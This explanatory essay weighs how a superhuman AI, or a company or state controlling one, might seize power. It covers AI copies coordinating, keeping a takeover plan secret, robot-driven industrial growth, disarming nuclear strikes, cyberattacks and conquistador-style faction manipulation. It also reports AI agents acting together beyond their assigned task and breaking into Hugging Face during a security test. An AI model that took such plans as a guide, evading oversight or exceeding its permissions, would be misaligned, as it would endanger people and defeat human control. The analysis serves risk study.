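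An AI without its own factories and power stations would still need people to run the ones it depended on. A company or government trying to seize power also needs cooperation from its staff, officials and usually soldiers, any of whom might refuse or warn others. Chan and colleagues point out that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose support a would-be ruler needs. Somebody who controlled obedient AIs might therefore gain power without persuading many people.

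### Whether the copies would act together

Copies of the same AI might not behave as one side, although Karnofsky counts them as one. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. Two identical copies of it will still play to win against each other. AI copies in different places also receive different information, and each may have to guess what the others will do.

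In the Stockfish example, the copies' goals conflict because each is trying to win for its own side. Copies of an AI would share a goal if they were all trying to make a particular company grow, but they would compete if each was trying to get computing power for itself. Copies that reliably followed instructions would not need aims of their own to work together, because their owner could organise them like the staff of a large company.

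Many of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 security test acted together outside their assigned task. Karnofsky's scenario requires much more, because the AIs would have to keep a common aim for months or years while working for different owners. Sable's worry about its successor suggests another difficulty. If an AI can't be sure that a better version would share its aims, it may also be unable to trust copies of itself that have since been trained differently.

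### Mistakes in a long plan

A plan to take over the world would involve many steps over a long period, and today's AI often needs human help with tasks that last only a few hours. A company using AI openly can correct mistakes as they happen, but an AI working in secret has no supervisor to help it, and one mistake may reveal the whole plan.

More copies make secrecy harder. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing the plan, independently of the others. With 1,000 copies, the plan has a 37% chance of staying secret for a year. With 10,000 copies, the chance is less than one in 20,000. A secret plan would therefore be safest with few copies, but Karnofsky's argument depends on having many copies.

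The AIs could avoid this problem if most of them knew nothing about the plan until the last moment, though they would then have to join with little preparation. Exposure might also matter less than the calculation assumes. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents in which AIs are caught trying to cause trouble, but he does not think people would stop using AI because of them. If people treated each incident as a fault in one product, the other copies could carry on.

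### Other AIs on the human side

People facing a hostile AI would have AIs of their own, but Karnofsky argues that these would not help if all the AIs sided with one another against people. His argument applies only to AIs acting for themselves. If a company or government tried to use obedient AI to take power, its rivals could use their own obedient AIs to resist.

The rivals would probably have plenty of computing for this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing is outside the leading AI companies, though those companies' share may grow considerably within a few years. Suppose that the owner of the first weakly superhuman AI had a fifth of the world's AI chips, and that everyone else's models did half as much useful work per chip. The others could still do twice as much AI work as the owner if they acted together.

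They would also need to know that their AIs were on their side. Many companies and governments use the same few models, so if one of those models had hidden aims, copies of it might already be working for both sides.

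## Turning research into factories and weapons

A large AI workforce could design weapons quickly, but its owner would still have to build them. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, more than six years after scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The American programme spent most of its money on factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and only a small part on designing the weapon.

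A research result usually passes through five stages before it becomes military power. Suppose that a new missile takes 12 years without AI, and that AI shortens each stage as follows:

| Stage | Without AI | With AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 years | 1 month | Very little |
| Experiments | 2 years | 1 year | Tests that have to follow one another |
| Prototypes | 2 years | 1 year | Making parts and flying the missile |
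| Production | 3 years | 2 years | Building a factory and getting materials |
| Deployment | 2 years | 1 year | Delivering missiles and training crews |

Design goes 36 times as fast, but the missile still takes about five years, so the whole process is only 2.4 times as fast.

Malicious software and engineered diseases are partial exceptions, because neither needs much manufacturing. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. An attacker could therefore have a disease ready long before anyone had the means to stop it.

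### A century of progress in ten years

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They note that the cost of running a model of a given ability had been falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI systems doing research by 25 each year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

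The paper's forecast covers the ten years after AI does as much research as people. In the conservative case, training runs stop growing and there is no software feedback loop. Efficiency rises 2.5-fold and computing power doubles each year, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold over the decade. Elsewhere the paper gives ten billion-fold, which does not match its yearly rates. The aggressive case keeps the 25-fold yearly rate and reaches 100 trillion-fold.

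The conservative case could apply to a weakly superhuman AI, since this case requires more AI researchers but not cleverer ones. It also fits later evidence better than the 25-fold rate does. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, the capacity to run AI agents would rise about 4 million-fold in ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how research effort translates into technology with the same growth equation that economists apply to AI software. For technology across the whole economy, they set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, so r is only 0.31. With 4% more researchers each year, technology then improves by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century at that rate makes the economy about 3.5 times as productive. Achieving the same gain in ten years takes roughly 600 to 1,000 times as much research effort. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement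 to 10,000 times, which is still far below 10 million.

This allowance may be much too small, because it assumes that extra thinking can always make up, at least in part, for a shortage of laboratories. Suppose instead that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, that thinking counts for 70% of research, and that the number of laboratories stays fixed. Research effort could then never rise more than 3.3-fold, and a decade would bring less than 25 years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people, and later robots, to run many more experiments, so their forecast depends on how quickly laboratories can expand. They also consider a case in which extra researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that must happen in order. They concede that even 10 million times the research effort would then not clearly produce a century of progress in a decade.

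Their forecast is also an average over all fields. They note that technology could advance by a century even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, as long as mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced enough. But somebody trying to conquer the world would need progress in particular capabilities, such as finding submarines.

### Robots that build robots

Factories today need people, so adding machines without adding workers eventually yields little extra output. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, they could mine materials, make parts and build more factories and robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid growth that would follow.

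Davidson and Hadshar divide this process into three stages in *The industrial explosion*. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers and factories run themselves. In the last stage, machines build products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss this stage in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* and also consider the case for an economy that doubles every week.

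On current rates of building factories and robots, MacAskill and Moorhouse think that output could double every few years or even every few months. The difference matters enormously over a decade. If a company starts with 10,000 robots and the factories to make more, its stock grows like this:

| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Robots after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.3 | 100,000 |
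| 2 years | 5 | 320,000 |
| 1 year | 10 | 10 million |
| 6 months | 20 | 10 billion |

With a one-year doubling time, the company makes about 5 million robots in the last year, roughly a twentieth of the world's annual car production. If it needs three years to develop the robots and open the first factories, it has time for only seven doublings and ends with 1.3 million robots. A state that converted its car industry could start with far more, so a large industrial country is much better placed than a company working in secret.

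The robots also have to be good enough to replace people. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though they expected it to improve rapidly. They also expect robots to get cheaper as companies make more of them. Solar power has followed this pattern, with its price per watt falling more than 200-fold since 1976 as installed capacity grew more than 100,000-fold.

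### Construction, mines and permits

Robots can double every six months only if the supply of everything that goes into them doubles as quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that power stations and high-tech factories, such as those for electric cars, take about one to three years to build, excluding permit delays. Chip plants can take longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first modern factory in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production in late 2024, although it already knew how to make the chips.

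Construction time slows growth much as generation time slows AI research. Suppose each factory in a group steadily makes enough equipment in a year to equip one new factory. If new factories could open as soon as their equipment was ready, the group would grow about 22,000-fold in ten years. If each new factory took two years to build, the group would grow less than 40-fold.

Mines are slower still, often taking more than a decade to go from discovery to production. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the Earth will run short of the main industrial materials, because people have used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper, aluminium and silicon. They also estimate that solar panels on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much energy as the world uses today. But these resources limit how large industry can eventually become, and a ten-year contest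 depends more on how fast materials and power can reach the factories.

Governments could remove some of the delay. A state that feared losing a war might waive permits, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a few countries willing to relax their rules would be enough to start rapid industrial growth. Workers could also build many plants at the same time. Neither waiving permits nor building in parallel would help much with an experiment that needs a fixed amount of time. Engineers who want to know whether a part will survive five years at sea can test it under harsher conditions for a few months, but they cannot be sure it will fail in the same way.

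Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, regulation and supply chains for specialised materials might prevent even generally superhuman AI from speeding up technological progress much. They concede more than MacAskill and Moorhouse do, even though they take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously.

### Designing without experiments

Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could avoid most of these delays through molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines build things by guiding reactive molecules into place. In a scenario he published in 2008, an AI works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. It then gets somebody to mix the vials that arrive, either by paying or tricking them. The proteins form a simple machine, which builds better ones. He imagined this might take about a week.

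His premise is that scientists learn much less from each observation than they could. He suggested that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam might be considering Einstein's theory of gravity by the third frame. A mind that used evidence this well could predict the results of most experiments without doing them.

Three frames of a falling apple fit a great many theories, however, so thinking of the right theory does not mean knowing that it is right. In chemistry, scientists already know the basic laws, but computers cannot solve the equations exactly for large molecules, so designers have to use approximations and check them against experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect good simulations to replace many physical tests, which could shorten the work without eliminating it.

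Chemists have also disputed whether such machines are possible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, argued in 2001 that mechanical "fingers" would be too bulky and too sticky to place individual atoms. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular manufacturing, replied that his designs did not need such fingers, and that living cells already assemble molecules precisely. Smalley answered that cells do this in water, which limits what they can make. Like Drexler, MacAskill and Moorhouse think biology proves that some kinds of molecular manufacturing are possible, but they expect nanotechnology to arrive late in a period of rapid technological progress.

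A large margin over humans would matter more here than in most engineering. Suppose a molecular machine has 100 parts and the AI predicts each part's behaviour correctly 95% of the time. The chance that the machine works at the first attempt is 0.6%. At 99.9% accuracy, it is about 90%. An AI with the higher accuracy could skip most of the many rounds of tests that the less accurate one would need.

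AlphaFold 2 can predict the folded shapes of many proteins, yet nobody has built a machine like the one in Yudkowsky's scenario. This shows that predicting how proteins fold was not the only difficult step, but it does not refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold 2 is not a superintelligence.

### What a disarming strike requires

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to world domination, because even a weak country can use them to do terrible damage to a strong one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked in *Foreign Affairs* whether AI could remove this obstacle. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they point out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea but little ability to make it give way on matters it cares about.

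Deterrence depends on a secure "second strike", the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. To remove it, an attacker could destroy every weapon in a "splendid first strike", disable the systems that carry launch orders, or stop the missiles that survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think all three will probably remain extremely difficult. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried, and argues that a large AI lead could make a successful strike affordable by the mid-2030s. Their accounts of the task largely agree:

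| Target | What the attacker must do | How AI could help | How the defender could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Find and destroy all of them at once | Combine sonar, satellite and magnetic data | Use decoys, jamming and quieter submarines |
| Mobile launchers | Track trucks that move and hide | Search satellite images much faster | Cover roads, build decoys, drive faster |
| Missile silos | Hit each one almost directly before it fires | Make missiles faster and more accurate | Build more silos, or launch on warning |
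| Command systems | Cut every route for launch orders | Find flaws in software | Use deep bunkers, separate networks and orders given in advance |
| Surviving missiles | Stop them within about 30 minutes | Tell warheads from decoys, make interceptors cheaper | Add missiles, decoys and other ways to deliver bombs |

Submarines are especially hard to find because seawater blocks radar, the ocean is so large, and they are so quiet that they have sometimes collided under water. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous.

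Even a small chance of failure against each target makes total success much less likely when there are many targets. Suppose a country has six submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher would have only a 27% chance of destroying them all, if the attempts were independent. In practice, one hidden fault might ruin every attempt. The attacker also can't rehearse the operation against the real targets.

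Pimpale thinks satellites could find submarines by the faint wakes they leave or with laser pulses, which can reach about 200 metres below the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Winter-Levy replies that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which cannot stay out for long. He cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

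Other countries could see such a fleet of satellites and drones being built, but they might not notice an attacker getting better at analyzing data it already had. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore take sudden progress in AI seriously, since it might expose mobile launchers before their owner knew it needed new ways to hide them. Even then, the attacker's leaders would have to trust the AI enough to risk their own cities on it.

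AI could also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's argument that AI may be better at creating military deception than at seeing through it. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) includes deception among the uses of AI that the American military should pursue.

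### The price of missile defence

Missile defence would make a first strike less demanding, because the attacker could intercept some of the warheads that the strike missed. If the strike destroyed 95% of 300 warheads, 15 would remain. A defence that stopped 90% of those would still let through one or two on average.

The usual problem with missile defence is cost. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles can outpace the side building defences. He argues that AI could reverse this by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork. If interceptors cost $100,000, a country with a large AI lead could build them faster than its rival could afford new missiles.

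However, that example works only if interceptors become 100 times cheaper, and Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware. With a tenfold fall, each interceptor would cost as much as the missile it had to stop, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve through thinking alone. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and development makes up 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%. If AI made all of this free, total costs would fall only to between a half and a third of today's level. A tenfold fall would also require production to become about 70–80% cheaper. Pimpale argues that much of the price of parts comes from research and testing. A star tracker, the device that works out which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only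 a few thousand dollars' worth of components. His forecast is possible, but it depends on AI transforming the suppliers as well as the main manufacturers.

Winter-Levy mentions a possible American missile defense system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. If it cost a tenth as much, the United States could easily afford it. Defending against Russia would still require a much larger system, and Russia could meanwhile build more missiles or deliver its bombs in other ways, such as by underwater drone.

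### Cyberattack as a shortcut

Software needs no factories, so a cyberattack might avoid many of these delays. Mitre (2025) warned the US Senate in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". The Washington Times (2025) quotes his example of a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the victim unable to retaliate with a cyberattack. That would be a great advantage, but the victim might still have nuclear weapons.

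Cyberattacks have achieved much less than many experts expected. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, notes that they played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of skilled work, which makes them hard to coordinate with a military campaign.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three obstacles to large cyberattacks: attackers cannot reliably predict the effects, secrecy rules hinder them, and there are too few experts. AI would help mainly with the shortage of experts. A weakly superhuman AI with millions of copies could almost eliminate that shortage, but its owner would still have trouble predicting an attack's effects.

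That uncertainty is most serious for attacks on nuclear command systems. An attacker cannot test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. Any model of the network would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of it. Lalwani also points out that cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may order the crew to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack might instead delay the response, giving the attacker more time to find weapons.

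### Ruling the world and destroying it

A first strike that destroys 90% of an enemy's arsenal may still leave enough weapons to devastate the attacker. Winter-Levy describes a long-running disagreement about whether such a strike would be worth anything. Many academics think it would not, since the attacker would suffer unbearable damage either way, but American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On the American view, a country with a partial advantage could make more believable threats, and its rivals might sometimes give way. But it could not dictate terms on everything, because a rival facing conquest would have little reason to hold back its remaining weapons.

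Engineered diseases could also cause destruction without giving their owner power. A disease that killed people everywhere would also kill its owner's soldiers and workers, unless they had a vaccine or some other protection.

Nuclear deterrence works differently against an AI acting for itself. The AI may not care about any country's cities, and countries might not know whom to threaten. But if it still depends on power stations and chip factories that people run, a nuclear war could destroy it too. Once robots can maintain and rebuild everything it needs, retaliation becomes a much weaker threat. An industrial explosion could therefore undermine deterrence even if nuclear-armed submarines stayed hidden.

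Someone might also take control of a nuclear-armed state from within. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that hidden instructions in an automated army could let insiders use it for a coup. The new rulers would gain the country's missiles without fighting that country, but would still face every other nuclear power.

### Which tasks need a strongly superhuman AI

The main tasks differ a great deal in how much they depend on intelligence, physical resources and the opponent's response:

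| Task | Weakly superhuman AI within ten years? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Design better missiles, drones and satellites | Very likely | Testing |
| Raise a large country's industrial output tenfold | Plausible | Construction and materials |
| Build a world-beating robot army from a small, secret start | Unlikely | Too few doublings, and the factories would be visible |
| Badly disrupt a poorly defended country by cyberattack | Likely | Predicting the effects |
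| Develop a catastrophic disease | Plausible | Tests and access to laboratories |
| Destroy most of a small nuclear arsenal | Plausible | Hidden launchers |
| Stop every missile from a large nuclear power that has time to respond | Unlikely | Decoys, cost and submarines |
| Build molecular factories with few experiments | Probably needs a strongly superhuman AI | Predicting chemistry almost perfectly |

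These are rough judgements, and those about nuclear weapons depend heavily on the opponent. If a rival did nothing for ten years, a superpower with a weakly superhuman AI might be able to build the satellites, drones and interceptors that Pimpale describes. A rival that kept adding decoys and missiles could probably preserve its deterrent, even with less advanced technology. To defeat that rival quickly, the AI would need a method that human experts had not prepared for and could not soon counter, and it would have to be confident the method would work the first time. A strongly superhuman AI is much more likely to find such a method, but even it might need years to build the equipment.

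## Whether a lead would last against rivals

A new missile or cyberweapon can give its owner a decisive advantage only if nobody else has anything comparable. Other companies and governments will be working on AI too, so the owner of the first mildly superhuman system needs a large enough lead to use the system before the others catch up.

### The argument from a thirty-year lead

People who doubt that one project could dominate the world often compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, when many countries made progress at once and bought and stole one another's technology. In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepted this comparison, along with Christiano's slogan that progress will be 10 to 100 times faster this time. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project or a single AI would become able to take over the world.

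He first asked how well a country would do against the world of an earlier date, and borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use. If one side is d points stronger, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a 400-point lead gives about a 91% chance. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had roughly that lead over the entire world of 1910. If fighter planes built 30 years apart met in battle, he thought, the newer ones would stop winning only when they ran out of ammunition. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years before. If progress is 10 times as fast, a lead of 3 years would do the work of 30. If it is 100 times as fast, 0.3 years, or less than four months, would be enough.

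Kokotajlo made clear that these are guesses by analogy. They fit the period before nuclear weapons better than the period since, because a state with the nuclear missiles of 1996 could still destroy the cities of a state with the technology of 2026.

Kokotajlo also argued that a project could get this far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everyone's public ideas as well as its own secret ones. Suppose that the rest of the world publishes 900 ideas in a year, the leading project finds 100 and keeps them secret, and its nearest rival finds 80 and does the same. The leader can now use 1,000 ideas and the rival 980, even though the leader found only a tenth of the ideas it uses. If more ideas also make research faster, the gap keeps growing.

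Kokotajlo thought that such secrecy could last long enough because spying and leaking depend on people, who would not become 10 to 100 times better at either. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. England failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but a whole economy has far more leaks than one company. A project with rich backers could also go years without selling its technology. DeepMind was then costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

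In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing early in the takeoff. The leader starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. But at 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years of progress, and much of that range is below his own 30-year threshold.

### Secret ideas and calendar time

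Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which as far as he could tell none of his critics had spotted. He had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

He compares two projects that keep everything secret to identical accelerating cars. If one sets off three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the distance grows only slightly, and the second car soon needs much less than three seconds to cover it.

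How long a lead lasts depends partly on how much new research is public. Suppose a project is three years ahead when everyone speeds up tenfold. If every project makes all its own progress in secret, the leader stays three years ahead, which now amounts to 30 years of progress at the old pace. If all new progress is public, the leader's only secrets are those from its original three-year lead, and rivals working ten times as fast can rediscover them in under four months. Kokotajlo thought a leader might get 90% of its new ideas from public research, which is much closer to the fully public case. Keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

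He told a reader that his corrected argument led to something close to the opposite conclusion. But he still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive advantage if a project could keep it, and that leads of this size are fairly common in technology. He thought it would probably also be enough for one company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He expected a decisive advantage to be more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change, because spying would not speed up as much as AI.

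A company whose own AI does most of its research would rely more on secret ideas and less on published ones, so its lead in time should be easier to keep. But its rivals' AIs may find many of the same ideas independently.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose the leader is four months ahead when AI research is running at ten times today's pace. It is then ahead by 40 months of present progress, which is roughly the time that separated GPT-4 from GPT-6 Astra. But the lead stays at four months only if rivals take as long to catch up as they do now. If AI also helps them to copy, steal and rediscover the leader's methods, it shrinks:

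| How much faster rivals catch up | Lead in calendar time | Lead in months of present progress |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 4 months | 40 |
| 2 times | 2 months | 20 |
| 5 times | 24 days | 8 |
| 10 times | 12 days | 4 |

If the rate at which rivals catch up increases as much as the pace of research does, the leader is no further ahead than it would be today and has only 12 days to use its advantage.

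Some kinds of copying will probably stay slow. A spy may need years to rise through an organisation, and one reader of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that stolen source code is of limited use until the thief's engineers understand it. But AI could explain the code to them, and a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model immediately without understanding how its developer trained it.

Even in the top row, the leader has to act within four months. That might be long enough to prepare a cyberattack, but it is much too short to build and equip a new missile factory.

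### How far apart developers are now

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show how quickly the ability to run advanced AI spreads. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI counted close results as ties, which shortens the lag. It is six months if the open model must have the higher score.

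The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since Epoch AI finds that the best score rises by 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Government evaluators have found similar lags. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow computer-security tasks, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

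| Comparison | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, overall | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, computer security | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, computer security, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
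| Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The leading closed models are much closer to one another. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on Epoch AI's index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, but Epoch AI found that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months.

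Those seven weeks are how long a single model leads. A company can lead for longer by replacing its own model, as OpenAI did when o3-pro overtook o3. Many of the changes of leader were also very small. The best score rises by about two points in seven weeks, while Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model's score is often about ten points wide, so some of the changes may be noise. The count is good evidence that several models stayed close, but weaker evidence about which was best in any given week.

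### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these figures leave out unreleased models. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, for example, came from a model that nobody outside the company could use. Epoch AI warns that the leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its four-month figure may be too low.

The four-month estimate may also be too low because developers of open models seem to train them harder for public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private test results and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Part of this difference may come from outside companies running open models badly during private tests, though the people running several of the tests took care to avoid this.

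Hidden models can make a lead look too small, or too large if the second-placed company is hiding one. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in computer-security ability it has observed. Both jumps came in April 2026, so even an advance of that size did not leave the nearest rival far behind for long.

If the leading companies did stop publishing, as Kokotajlo imagined, an index of released models would show no progress by the leader even while its lead was growing, when people would most need to know. The indexes also leave out computing power. A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies.

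### Small forces that conquered empires

A small lead might still be enough if the side that has it is very good at using it. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes three European commanders of the early sixteenth century who beat much larger opponents:

| Commander | His own force | Opponent | Conditions that helped | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
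| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men at first | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | Resentful subject cities, then smallpox | About 2 years |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers | The larger Inca Empire | Civil war and plague | 40 years to full control |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men | Trading states around the Indian Ocean, some with more cannon than he had | Local rivalries, but no plague | 7 years, for strategic ports only |

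Steel armour, horses, ships and guns gave the Europeans an advantage in battle, but Kokotajlo doubts that equipment fully explains their success. If Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his weapons and then left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised this kind of conquest elsewhere and their victims had not. They took rulers hostage, broke promises when they could get away with it and turned local factions against one another. They succeeded even while fighting among themselves. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him.

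Kokotajlo infers that an AI might only have to be somewhat more cunning than its opponents to take over the world, as Cortés was, and might not need godlike technology. If so, a weakly superhuman AI could be capable of a takeover.

Matthew Barnett and other critics replied that disease was the main reason the conquistadors won. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro, killed their emperor and his heir, and set off the civil war. By some estimates it killed 60–90% of the population within a few years. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century, even though many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas.

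Kokotajlo answered that an empire that had lost 90% of its strength was still vastly stronger than Pizarro's band, and that disease did not help Afonso. Barnett thought such losses would do far more than shrink a state, because its chain of command would collapse. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that small forces can overcome much stronger powers in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three history books.

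Historians give disease more weight than he does. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a textbook chapter, credits smallpox as much as military strength for the fall of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists several causes, including the invaders' boldness, their guns and horses, and divisions within the empires.

The local allies may have mattered even more than the disease. In the final attack on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so his own men were roughly 1% of his side. He took charge of a rebellion that was already likely, rather than overpowering Mexico with 500 men. The Spanish later broke their treaties with the allies who had won the war for them.

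Cortés and Pizarro gained power partly by siding with one local faction against another. An AI could do something similar by advising one human faction against another and making itself indispensable. Their conquests are a precedent for a mildly superhuman AI gaining power, but a poor one for its doing so everywhere within ten years. Each man conquered a region whose people had never dealt with such invaders, whereas an AI would face governments that could see what happened to its first victim and would have similar AIs of their own within months.

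### Theft and alliances

In his first argument, Kokotajlo played down the disadvantage of hoarding technology. Christiano objected that a company that sells its technology can spend the proceeds on research, so one that refuses to sell will fall behind. In normal times, investors can support a secretive project for years. But if the economy doubled every year, a backer who started out rich could soon have much less money than companies that had been selling AI all along.

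A company can avoid much of this problem by selling access to its AI without revealing how it works, as the leading developers do now. But rivals can still train their own models on the AI's answers, which developers call distillation. The company could keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker one, but it would earn less.

Rivals could also pool their research. Kokotajlo doubted that such an alliance would work well, because its members would have to keep their shared discoveries from the leader and a large group leaks more than a single company. He also noted that the second to tenth most powerful countries could usually defeat the strongest if they united, but they rarely do. He expected two or three alliances of similar strength. If he was right, the alliances would probably prevent any one company from dominating, but one of them could become the dominant project.

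### Defending with a slightly worse AI

A rival does not have to match the leader's AI to defend itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help fight them off, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic thinks he exaggerates, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

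A leader can also help everyone else to prepare. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to fix flaws in their software before the public could use the model, and that disclosures of software flaws reached a record in June. But attackers can learn from each published fix where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, in a test, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Attackers with a model months behind the frontier could therefore break into systems whose owners were slow to update, and a leader with a better model should find this easier.

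### Sabotage

Rivals who can't catch up might try to slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states would stop any rival that came close to building a superintelligence, because it would threaten their survival. These states could start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, if necessary, go as far as firing missiles at data centres. The three argue that this threat would deter every state from trying to build a superintelligence alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

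They think that a crude version of MAIM already exists, because large training runs need enormous data centres that nobody can hide. To make it more stable, they want states to build data centres far from cities, agree on which projects are acceptable and allow AI-assisted inspections. They also propose strict controls on advanced chips, to limit the number of countries and groups that need deterring.

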